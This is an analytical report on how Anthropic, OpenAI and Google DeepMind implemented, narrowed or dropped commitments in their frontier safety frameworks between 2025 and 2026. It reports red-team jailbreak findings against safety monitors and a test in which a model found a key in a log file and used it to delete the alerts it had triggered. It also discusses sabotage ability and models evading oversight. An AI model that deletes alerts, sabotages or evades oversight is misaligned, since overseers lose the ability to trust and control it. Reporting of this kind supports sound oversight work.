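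When someone reports a jailbreak, Anthropic has a language model write many variations of it and retrains the filters on them. In one experiment, this cut the success rate of later attacks from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. Building and testing a new filter took two or three hours, though deploying it could take days. The retrained filters also blocked more harmless material. False alarms rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent on one set of advanced biology questions.

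Some legitimate researchers need answers that the filters would block. Anthropic exempts them from particular filters after manually checking that their organisation is genuine, has basic security and has followed the rules on use. It continues to monitor them and can switch the filters back on.

Anthropic kept its promise on deployment by the standard in force in May 2025, which was looser than the original. The 2023 standard required expert red-teamers to fail, so four successes in the chemical weapons challenge would have been hard to call a pass. Version 2.0 had replaced this with a general requirement that realistic attackers be "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently, without a set number of hours or a pass mark. Anthropic interpreted this as a duty to put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, and acknowledged that others might read it more strictly.

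*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) presents a later filter system that adds less than a fortieth as much computing as one earlier design. Testers attacked it for more than 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

### Protecting the weights

For the security half of ASL-3, Anthropic added more than 100 controls, many of them standard practice at other security-conscious organisations. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Company computers run only software on an approved list, and changes to the most sensitive code need extra review.

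The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights. Because the weights are so large, this would give defenders time to notice a theft. For example, copying a one-terabyte model at one megabyte a second would take more than 11 days. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and said they were not yet low enough to make theft very difficult for someone who had already broken in.

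Anthropic gave no test results for these measures comparable to those for the filters. It did report that 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or related roles, just inside the 5 to 10 percent it expected under its policy.

It is harder to tell whether the security was on time than whether the filters were. The filters had to be ready when customers got the model, but the weights needed protection from the moment they existed, and Anthropic had tested many versions of Claude Opus 4 during training. Anthropic announced ASL-3 security on launch day, so whether it was on time depends on how much of it was already working in the preceding weeks.

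### The insider exclusion

On 14 May, eight days before the launch, Anthropic changed which insiders its ASL-3 security standard covered. The only insiders the previous version explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working for a foreign intelligence service. Version 2.2 excluded "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders", and defined a sophisticated insider as one who has, or can request, access to "systems that process model weights". The standard still covered employees without such access, who are the least able to steal a model.

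On its page of policy updates, Anthropic called this a "minor revision". It explained in the policy's change log that the danger at CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause this than theft is. The few employees who could steal the weights therefore add little risk. ASL-3 security also applies to a threshold for automated AI research, but Anthropic's main worry there was AI systems sabotaging the company from within, which does not require theft.

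The day after the launch, Greenblatt (2025), chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* that "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" was not how such policies should work. He pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees the exclusion covered, and that it could be a large share of the technical staff. Criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so if Anthropic's systems could not withstand a dishonest employee, they might not withstand a criminal group using an honest employee's account. The policy still promised protection against such groups.

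Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic had been out of compliance before the change, since a company that already met the old standard would have had little reason to lower it. Greenblatt acknowledged that there are innocent explanations. For example, Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep. Outsiders can't settle this without knowing when Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that its model had reached the threshold, and which attacks its security could stop on that day.

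Anthropic's reasoning is fairly persuasive for biological weapons, and Greenblatt was partly sympathetic to it. If one employee steals the weights, thousands of amateurs don't get them unless the thief or a buyer spreads them. The reasoning is weaker for AI research, because a model that can do a junior researcher's job would be valuable to a rival, and ASL-3 security has to suffice until a model reaches a much higher threshold. The argument also didn't depend on anything that happened in May 2025, and Anthropic could have made it months earlier, so the approaching launch probably prompted the change.

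Anthropic narrowed this promise by leaving out insiders with access, so its standard falls short of RAND's SL3 in an important respect. But the controls remained in place, and the two-person rule still makes theft by an employee harder. Anthropic also said in its launch announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, that it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

In late 2025, a separate dispute arose over how far Anthropic had narrowed the promise. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, noted that Anthropic keeps copies of its weights in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The policy promised protection against corporate spies, yet an executive at one of these companies could probably get a team physical access to the machines. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's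 deputy head of information security, replied that ASL-3 protections also applied in the cloud. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, argued that the May revision had excluded this threat, which implied that staff at a cloud provider could count as insiders.

Habryka estimated that this reading covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas others who had read the policy had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky disputed the estimate, doubting that thousands of people at the partner companies had authorised access to the weights. But later in their exchange he said he had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights, and that even after asking around he was not sure why the clause referred to systems that process the weights. The theft Habryka described is improbable, and he thought so too. But a senior Anthropic employee could not explain the wording, so outsiders are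 unlikely to be able to work out whom the standard covers.

### The promise to define ASL-4

In 2023 Anthropic had also promised to define ASL-4, including its warning-sign tests, before training an ASL-3 model. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published on launch day, quotes the original wording: "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3".

Anthropic did part of this in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which took effect on 31 March. The policy added a second weapons threshold, CBRN-4, for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state program. A model would cross it if, for example, it let a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists approach the work of a world-class state bioweapons team.

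Anthropic also split its threshold for AI research in two. A model reaches the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. It reaches the upper one, AI R&D-5, if it speeds up AI progress enough to fit two years' worth into one. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year, so two years' growth in one would be roughly 1,000-fold. The lower threshold requires ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic has dealt with the risks of models pursuing goals of their own. The upper one requires at least ASL-4 security.

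In the same revision, Anthropic "decided not to maintain a commitment" to define the next level's tests in advance. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, because dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It recorded the decision in the policy's change log, but the summary on its updates page mentioned only the new promise.

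Anthropic had released a model under ASL-3 without publicly defining ASL-4, which seemed to Obsolete like a quiet retreat. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the October 2024 revision had redefined the levels as sets of safeguards. The spokesperson rejected the suggestion that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, citing the need for board approval. After Obsolete published its article, Anthropic added that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the policy still lacked the detailed warning-sign tests originally promised.

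Both sides have a point. Anthropic had some ASL-4 tests by launch day and published results from them. The tests included problems in engineering harmless organisms, short tasks in computational biology, and an attempt by experts to get help designing new weapons. Claude Opus 4 did about as well as its predecessor on the first two, and the experts thought it unlikely to help specialists much. Anthropic therefore had a reasonable basis for saying that the model did not need ASL-4. But it had not defined ASL-4 itself. Its policy stated that CBRN-4 would probably require ASL-4 protections and left describing them to a future update.

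Anthropic withdrew the promise 52 days before it released Claude Opus 4, which would have tested it. Even the parts that Anthropic delivered probably came later than the 2023 policy required, since Claude Opus 4's training data ran to March 2025 and Anthropic published the new thresholds only at the end of that month. This did not make Claude Opus 4 more dangerous, because the model was well short of ASL-4, but it reduced the time available to prepare. Anthropic had expected ASL-4 security to take years of work, and without a published definition outsiders could not tell whether that work was on schedule.

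## OpenAI rewrites its framework and reaches High, April 2025 to mid-2026

OpenAI replaced its policy with version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, five weeks before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. In it, OpenAI wrote that none of its models had yet been capable enough to pose severe risks, even without safeguards, but that it was "on the cusp" of systems that would be. From then on, OpenAI would have to rely on safeguards to keep its models safe, rather than mainly on their limited capabilities.

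Version 2 has two thresholds. A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates an unprecedented route to such harm. OpenAI must have safeguards ready before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

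| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades | Low, medium, high, critical | High and Critical | Clarifies |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Only if it scores medium or below with safeguards | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Mostly clarifies |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Left to usage rules and monitoring | Loosens |
| Autonomy, nuclear and radiological threats | Tracked | Mostly studied, without thresholds | Loosens |
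| When to test | Before, during and after training, and whenever effective compute more than doubles | Before each covered release, and during development if forecasts justify it | Loosens |
| What to test | Versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse | Versions that rarely refuse, with fine-tuning if OpenAI plans to release the weights | Loosens |
| Outside audits | Promised | At OpenAI's discretion | Loosens |
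| Models that work against their developers | One sentence, about critical models | Safeguards for large-scale internal use of models that are High in cybersecurity | Tightens |
| Less careful rivals | No exception | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, on conditions | Loosens |

### What OpenAI owes before releasing a High model

The release rule changed less than it seemed. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk and would now consider releasing a high-risk one. But the 2023 limit applied to a model's score with safeguards, so OpenAI could already release a high-risk model if safeguards lowered its score to medium or below. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who thought version 2 was a step backwards overall, agreed in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that this part was "not a functional change".

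The bigger difference is in how OpenAI checks the safeguards. In 2023 it planned to rerun its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place and see whether the score fell. It now calls that approach flawed. A model can refuse every plainly worded question in a test and still answer the same questions after a jailbreak. Under version 2, OpenAI lists the ways a harm could occur, assigns safeguards to each and measures how well each safeguard works. The results go into a Safeguards Report for its Safety Advisory Group.

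This method is better, but it doesn't define what counts as passing. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, points out that "sufficiently minimize" could fit any level of danger, and that OpenAI did not explain how sure it had to be. It is therefore hard to imagine a release that would clearly break the rule.

OpenAI said it removed the Low and Medium grades because it had not used them in its work. Mowshowitz regretted the change because the grades had let outsiders see roughly how close a model was to High.

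### Risks that OpenAI stopped tracking

OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It decided that persuasion did not qualify. It now guards against persuasion only by banning the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying and by looking for influence operations among its users.

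Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that this was a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. An anonymous AI safety researcher thought it reasonable, partly because persuasion is difficult to measure before release. Mowshowitz argued that persuasion might meet the last criterion, because a sufficiently persuasive model could talk people out of stopping it, which might make the harm impossible to remedy. That is a good reason to keep testing for the extreme case, but it has little to do with ordinary propaganda, which OpenAI can look for after release.

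OpenAI also split up its old autonomy category. It still tracks a model's ability to speed up AI research, but it moved two other abilities to a list of "Research Categories", which it promises only to study. One is a model's ability to copy itself and survive. The other is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. OpenAI thought it understood these threats too poorly to set thresholds for them. Mowshowitz replied that autonomy was improving too quickly to leave on a research list. Within ten months OpenAI needed to measure long-range autonomy and had no reliable way to do so.

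OpenAI narrowed the High threshold for biology too. Under the 2023 framework, a model reached High if it enabled an expert to develop a new threat. In version 2, High covers only help for novices with known threats. Help for experts counts only at Critical, and only if the new threat is highly dangerous. A model that helped an expert create a new threat that was less dangerous would now cross neither threshold.

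### Less time for tests, and missing reports

Four days before OpenAI published version 2, the Financial Times reported that the company had drastically cut the time it gave to safety testing. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary of the report, eight people familiar with the work said staff and outside groups had recently been given only days to assess new models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 and now sometimes had less than a week. One tester said this was a time to be more cautious.

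After rushing its tests of GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI said it would allow more time in future. If the Financial Times's sources are right, it then allowed no more time than before, and perhaps less. Some of the reduction in testing time since GPT-4 may be harmless, because automated tests are much faster than tests done by people. But experts who probe a model by hand, or volunteers who try to complete a task with its help, can't do as much in five days as in six months.

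OpenAI said it changed its testing rules because it could now improve models through better reasoning, sometimes without a major training run, so it was releasing them more often and needed tests that could keep up. It runs automated tests on every model the framework covers, and adds slower "deep dives" by experts when the Safety Advisory Group asks for them. This reasoning explains why OpenAI dropped the rule about doubling compute, which would miss such improvements, but not why version 2 sets no minimum time for testing.

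Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that OpenAI had also quietly stopped requiring tests of fine-tuned models, which matter because further training can bring out abilities that prompting does not. According to the April commentary, OpenAI had never kept this promise and had also ignored its promise of independent audits. Version 2 withdraws the audit promise and has OpenAI bring in outside evaluators only if it decides that a release warrants them, which the commentary calls "weaker but more honest".

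OpenAI also promised to continue publishing its findings with each frontier release in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2. That same week it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Version 2 covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, but lesser updates only if their abilities have grown unexpectedly. OpenAI decides whether a model qualifies, so it can leave out a report without breaking its promise. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, told Goldman and Kahn that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish.

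The announcement also listed deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, among the releases for which OpenAI had already published findings. OpenAI launched the tool at the beginning of February 2025 but didn't publish its system card until about three weeks later. During those weeks, paying customers were using a system that outsiders could not assess, though the delay does not mean that OpenAI skipped the tests.

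### If a rival is less careful

The new clause about rivals applies if another company develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that kind of ability, but it must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
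- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support this.

OpenAI reasoned that its safeguards can do less good once a comparable system is available without them. A would-be attacker whom ChatGPT refuses to help could use the other system.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that the clause foreshadowed a race to the bottom and that competitive pressure governed the company's decisions. Mowshowitz viewed the clause more favourably because OpenAI would have to draw attention to a rival's recklessness to use it. But he worried that two companies could each call the other reckless, and suggested that a trusted third party compare them. The April commentary also approved of the clause, though its author did not trust OpenAI to stay ahead of the rival.

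The third condition should keep companies from endlessly undercutting each other's safeguards, because OpenAI could not go below the company it was responding to. But if that company had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet the condition with very few, and only its own judgment about overall risk would keep it from cutting that far. Anthropic had ruled out this sort of reasoning in 2023. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in the system cards for its first High models in biology and cybersecurity.

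### Biology: ChatGPT Agent, July 2025

OpenAI first treated a model as High on 17 July 2025, eight weeks after Anthropic activated ASL-3. The model was ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web, runs code and carries out long tasks for its user. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High to be cautious.

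The tests showed a modest improvement. ChatGPT Agent did no better than earlier models on a set of virology questions. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, also gave it ten very hard questions with answers scattered across the scientific literature. It answered four, while o3, which OpenAI had released in April, averaged 1.5. OpenAI argued that its earlier models had already been close to High, and that several small improvements could together bring a model to that level.

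This is a sensible way to treat gradual progress, but it means nobody can say which model first reached High. If ChatGPT Agent might have been High, o3 might have been too. OpenAI had sold o3 for three months without classifying it as High.

On release day OpenAI had these safeguards against misuse in place:

| Safeguard | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| Training to refuse weapons requests and withhold detailed help with risky biology | Safe answers to 87.9% of prompts from expert attackers and 96.9% of a sample resembling risky real traffic |
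| A fast filter that picks out biology from other topics | Caught 96% of biology content |
| A slower AI monitor that decides whether biology content is dangerous | Caught 83.8% of dangerous content in a deliberately difficult set |
| Account bans, after automated and human review | Reviewers banned every active tester in a two-day trial |
| A team to fix newly found jailbreaks, and a bounty for reporting them | Applications for the bounty opened that day |

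If the training and the slower monitor failed independently, an attempt as difficult as those in the tests would get past both about 2 percent of the time (0.121 × 0.162). The real figure could be much higher, because an attacker looks for one trick that defeats both and can keep trying.

OpenAI therefore had people attack the whole system. Sixteen testers with relevant PhDs made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. In each case, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided that the content was allowed. The research group FAR.AI found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours of testing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal jailbreaks over four rounds, helped by access to inside information. OpenAI later said that the institute attacked prototypes from May onwards and that OpenAI strengthened them after each round.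 OpenAI patched all seven jailbreaks before release and planned to send the institute the updated system for more tests.

OpenAI also gave people without a biology background two one-hour quizzes on making dangerous biological agents. With ChatGPT Agent, they averaged 50.5 percent on one quiz and 36.9 percent on the other, compared with 44.7 and 37.8 percent without it. These results are good evidence against a large effect in an hour, but much weaker evidence about a determined attacker, who according to OpenAI would need the model's help for weeks or months.

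OpenAI kept its promise on misuse. The safeguards were working on release day, and outsiders had made serious attempts to break them. *Risky Business*, an analysis by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls the approach industry-leading. One planned measure was not ready, but it was a programme to give vetted scientists a less restricted version, so the delay left no gap in protection. By July 2026, OpenAI had made the bounty permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026).

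The framework also required security controls for a High model. In the system card, OpenAI described its access controls, limits on data leaving its systems, and monitoring only in general terms. It did not report test results or say which attackers it expected to stop, so outsiders cannot test whether OpenAI kept this half of the promise.

### Cybersecurity: GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

OpenAI predicted in its November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that its models would soon reach High in cybersecurity. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as High.

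GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's main cybersecurity tests. It solved 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. In one attack, it set off too many alerts, found a key in a log file, and used the key to delete the alerts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that these tests are easier than attacks on well-defended targets. Passing them therefore does not prove that a model has High cybersecurity capability, but OpenAI could no longer rule it out.

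The safeguards against misuse resembled those for biology, with training, a two-stage monitor, and action against suspicious accounts. But defenders need many of the same skills as attackers, so OpenAI gave every logged-in user access to the advanced abilities by default. Only people who frequently used the riskier ones had to verify their identity.

These safeguards were in place on time but had known weaknesses. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks of the monitor and found six. In another 2,151 hours, testers found 132 cases in which the monitor failed to block something it should have. The UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. It succeeded on 78 percent of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 attempts at each.

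OpenAI decided to release the model before fixing the jailbreaks its testers had found, whereas in biology it had patched the institute's jailbreaks first. It argued that the worst cyberattacks are long campaigns, which give it time to notice and ban an attacker. This argument is plausible but depends heavily on detection. On a set of difficult examples, the monitor caught 89 percent of the answers it should have flagged, and about three in four of its alarms were false.

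### The disputed requirement

Reaching High in cybersecurity also triggered a requirement for OpenAI's own use of the model. A model that is good at hacking might get around the company's internal controls, particularly if it is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers did not intend.

In version 2, OpenAI lists each threshold's ability, risk and safeguards in separate columns of a table. In one line of the safeguards for High in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" if it uses the model internally on a large scale. The line cites an appendix on how to meet that standard and contains no other condition. In the risk column, however, OpenAI wrote that models able to bypass its controls could undermine its handling of every other risk "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability".

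The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards, breaking a commitment that California law by then required it to keep. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI replied that The Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that was High in cybersecurity and also had long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. OpenAI had said this in the system card, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous.

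Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Adler and Mowshowitz agreed, according to Gallagher.

OpenAI's reading has some support. Under its framework, OpenAI chooses safeguards to address particular risks, and the risk in this row depends on autonomy. The appendix cited in the disputed line also lets OpenAI meet the standard by showing that a model cannot act autonomously. The April 2025 commentary had noted in a footnote that the requirement might apply only to models with long-range autonomy, adding that "it's not clear". A reader with no stake in the launch had therefore found the text unclear ten months earlier, which supports OpenAI's claim of ambiguity but also means that OpenAI had plenty of time to fix the wording.

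The plain reading is still stronger. OpenAI put the condition in the column that describes the danger and left it out of the column that lists what it must do. Elsewhere in version 2, OpenAI says a "potential response" to long-range autonomy is to require a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that is High in any tracked category. The cybersecurity line would add little to that response if it also applied only to autonomous models.

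OpenAI's reading also raises a problem of evidence, because the company admitted in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. It relied instead on substitutes and its experts' judgment. Some of its evidence pointed to limited autonomy. For example, the model solved none of the challenges in an outside firm's test of multi-stage cyberattacks. But OpenAI also reported "improved long-horizon autonomy" in its network simulations, and US government testers saw the model keep making progress after tens of hours of work. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was much better at sabotage than its predecessors when told to attempt it, and warned that such gains could weaken arguments that a model is safe because it lacks certain abilities.

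OpenAI applied different standards to cybersecurity and long-range autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence otherwise. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the misalignment safeguards even under its own reading of the framework.

As partial protection, OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, and the results suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex had little tendency to misbehave. But OpenAI reviewed the model's actions only afterwards, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal use. On the plain reading, the required safeguards were missing on release day. They were probably due even earlier, since the requirement takes effect when staff begin using a model on a large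 scale.

The promise is best described as narrowed, because OpenAI published the less demanding interpretation on the day it released the first model the requirement applied to. It left correcting the framework itself to a future version. Fortune (2026) reported in July that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards.

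## Google DeepMind's framework and its recommended security levels, 2025 to 2026

In version 1.0 of its framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind listed dangerous capabilities and grades of protection but did not say which grade each capability required. In version 2.0, published on 4 February 2025, six days before the Paris summit, Google DeepMind (2025) specified a grade for each capability, but only for security. Version 3.0 followed in September 2025 and version 3.1 in April 2026.

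### The early 2025 target

When Google DeepMind (2024) launched the first version of its framework, it aimed to have it "fully implemented by early 2025". It probably met this target, but the only evidence is one sentence from the company. *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2025), the post that announced version 2.0, says the company had implemented the framework in its processes for evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0. The post does not explain what this involved or repeat the word "fully". There was also little security work to implement, because no threshold had a security level before version 2.0.

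In version 2.0, the company also dropped version 1.0's fixed testing intervals and said only that it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly". Without those intervals, its own staff can no longer check whether it is testing on schedule.

Google DeepMind also dropped two of its seven original thresholds. One covered help for experts developing new biological threats, and the other a model's ability to acquire resources and run more copies of itself. OpenAI cut back its thresholds in both areas two months later.

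### Which security level goes with which threshold

The levels follow the RAND scale, on which SL2 should stop opportunistic professional hackers and SL4 most operations by state hacking groups.

| What the model can do | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with limited resources cause mass harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2 | SL2 | SL2+ |
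| Automate cyberattacks on poorly defended organisations | SL2 | Dropped | Dropped |
| Greatly assist high-impact cyberattacks | SL2 | SL2 | SL2+ |
| Manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | Not included | SL2 | SL2+ |
| Substantially accelerate AI research | SL3 | SL3 | SL3 |
| Fully automate AI research | SL4 | SL4 | SL4 |
| Evade oversight well enough to undermine human control | None set | None set | None set |

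Google DeepMind recommended the highest security levels for AI research because a thief could use such a model to build more powerful ones. It kept the level for weapons low because the people such a model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it. For cyberattacks, it acknowledged that well-resourced states might want the model, but argued that defenders would improve too and that stricter security would slow innovation.

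The argument about weapons is flawed because the person who steals the model weights need not be the person who uses them. A skilled group could steal the weights and post them online, where anyone could use them without safeguards. Google DeepMind itself wrote that a leak could be highly damaging. Anthropic had promised security of roughly SL3 at its comparable threshold, although it later narrowed that promise to exclude some insiders.

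The thresholds also became harder to test. In version 2.0, a model reached the upper cyber level if it cut the cost of a serious attack by a factor of ten or more, and the lower AI research level if it sped up progress to, for example, twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 has neither number, so two honest people could disagree about whether the same results show that a model has reached a threshold. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that the company had "sharpened" its definitions to pick out the most critical threats. The new misuse definitions do focus on severe harm, and they measure the added harm against a world without generative AI, a fixed baseline much like Anthropic's.

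### Recommendations, with an exception for what rivals do

*DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critique of version 1.0, criticized the company for often using the word "aim" and never using "commit". Later versions "recommend" security levels. Google DeepMind describes each level as the minimum that the whole field should apply to the models it covers, and adds that its own security may often be higher.

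Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) does little to bind the company to the security levels it recommends. Once a model reaches a critical level, the company can continue to develop or release it if the weights have the recommended security "or we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". Security can count as adequate, for example, if it matches what others apply to similar models. The company can also accept less security if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

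If Google and two rivals each had a model that could fully automate AI research and protected it at SL2, each could cite the other two to call its own security adequate, even though Google recommends SL4. Google would also struggle to compare their security accurately, because companies rarely reveal how well they could withstand a serious attack.

Google DeepMind addresses its security recommendations to the whole field because it considers security a collective-action problem. It wrote that they would be effective only if the entire field applied them, and "of limited social utility if not". In recommending SL4, it stressed that the field as a whole must take on that level. Anthropic later made a similar move towards industry-wide recommendations.

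This argument has some force if several companies have equally dangerous models, because a thief will go after the worst protected one and the others' spending on security achieves less. But a company that is months ahead has capabilities that can't be stolen from any rival, so its own security matters a great deal whatever the others do. Google DeepMind left itself free not to act alone, though it never said that it would refuse to.

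The rules on release contain a similar allowance. Google DeepMind may consider whether other public models are as capable and have weaker safeguards when it judges whether a risk is acceptable, because its own release would then add less danger. OpenAI's clause about careless rivals rests on the same idea, but OpenAI has to acknowledge publicly that it is using the clause and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind set itself neither condition. It therefore compares a model with a world without generative AI to decide whether the model is dangerous, but may compare it with rivals' models when deciding how to respond.

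Google DeepMind's firmest promise is to write a safety case when a model reaches a critical level for misuse, and to have an internal body approve it before release. A safety case is an argument, which others can assess, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Version 2.0 of the framework required an approved safety case only before "general availability". Version 3.0 extended the requirement to all external releases and, for models that reach the AI research levels, to large-scale use inside Google.

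Other parts of the procedure became weaker. In version 2.0, the company wrote that it might pause deployment or further development until it had adequate protections, and it named three councils that could approve a response plan. Version 3.0 omits the statement about a pause and refers only to "the appropriate governance function". The release rule still implies a delay if that body withholds approval, but the company no longer describes stopping development as a possible response.

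### What version 3.1 added

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below the critical levels and are meant to catch "significant" rather than "severe" harm. A model that reaches one needs a risk assessment and proportionate safeguards, but no safety case. There are two:

- **Weapons.** The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks causing significant harm.
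- **Stealth and situational awareness.** The model understands its own circumstances well enough, and can evade basic oversight well enough, that Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control.

The stealth level is almost word for word a level that Google DeepMind previously called critical. The demotion is less serious than it sounds, because version 3.0 labelled the company's whole approach to such models "illustrative only" and set no conditions for accepting the risk. The company now promises periodic risk assessments that cover high-risk uses inside Google, and additional safeguards if the risk from those uses is unacceptable. However, it can also accept the risk if it judges that a model is very unlikely to have the relevant harmful tendencies. It also deleted the next level up, which covered models that could undermine human control even while a monitor read their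 reasoning.

The new security standard, Security Level 2+, adds measures to SL2 against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google DeepMind's examples include dedicated insider-risk teams, background checks for staff with sensitive access, simulated attacks by sophisticated hackers, and a 24-hour response team. RAND introduces protection against these attackers at SL3, so the new standard includes much of what SL3 adds to SL2. Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction eleven months earlier, when it excluded insiders with access to its weights. But Google DeepMind says only that the standard "may include" the listed measures, and it can still judge a lower level adequate.

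*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of the research group GovAI, calls the update a meaningful improvement, mainly because of the tracked levels and the higher security standard. Its author objects that Google DeepMind does not explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins, or which tests would show that a model had reached the stealth level. The new governance section does not identify who can block a release. The company also does not say when it would consult outside experts or what it would show them.

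Some smaller changes also matter. Google DeepMind removed the words "for example" before its conditions for accepting a risk, which makes the conditions firmer. It now promises to review the framework every year rather than update it. More importantly, it now says it may decide on specific safeguards only "when a T/CCL is reached", meaning a tracked or critical capability level, because it cannot always anticipate what future models will need. That is probably true, but a company that chooses its safeguards after a model becomes dangerous has lost the time to build them. Securing that time was the main reason for making such promises in advance.

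On balance, version 3.1 is stricter than version 3.0, mainly on theft by insiders and on models that might evade control. Google still makes nearly every judgment under the policy.

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's best-known lapse was releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 without a model card, the document in which it describes a model's safety tests. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that this appeared to violate promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. At Seoul, Google had agreed to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of its safety evaluations, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. It had also agreed to share with governments the details it could not publish.

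Google then published a six-page model card. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, called its information on safety testing "meager", according to Fortune. A Google spokesperson said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that the company had reneged on its commitments, and promised a fuller technical report once the final version of the model was available to everyone. That August, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was meeting them.

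It is fair to call Google's publication late, because transparency about a model is most useful when people start using it. The Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing, so Google can say that it eventually complied, and it had published the technical report by August. The exceptions for risk and commercial secrets do not explain the delay, since Google was able to publish the card a little later.

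Google DeepMind's framework did not require publication. It says the company aims to tell governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious risk that the company has not dealt with, and may consider telling other organisations. Nothing suggests that Google skipped its tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but for several weeks outsiders could not find out what the tests had shown.

### Alert thresholds and the Argon report

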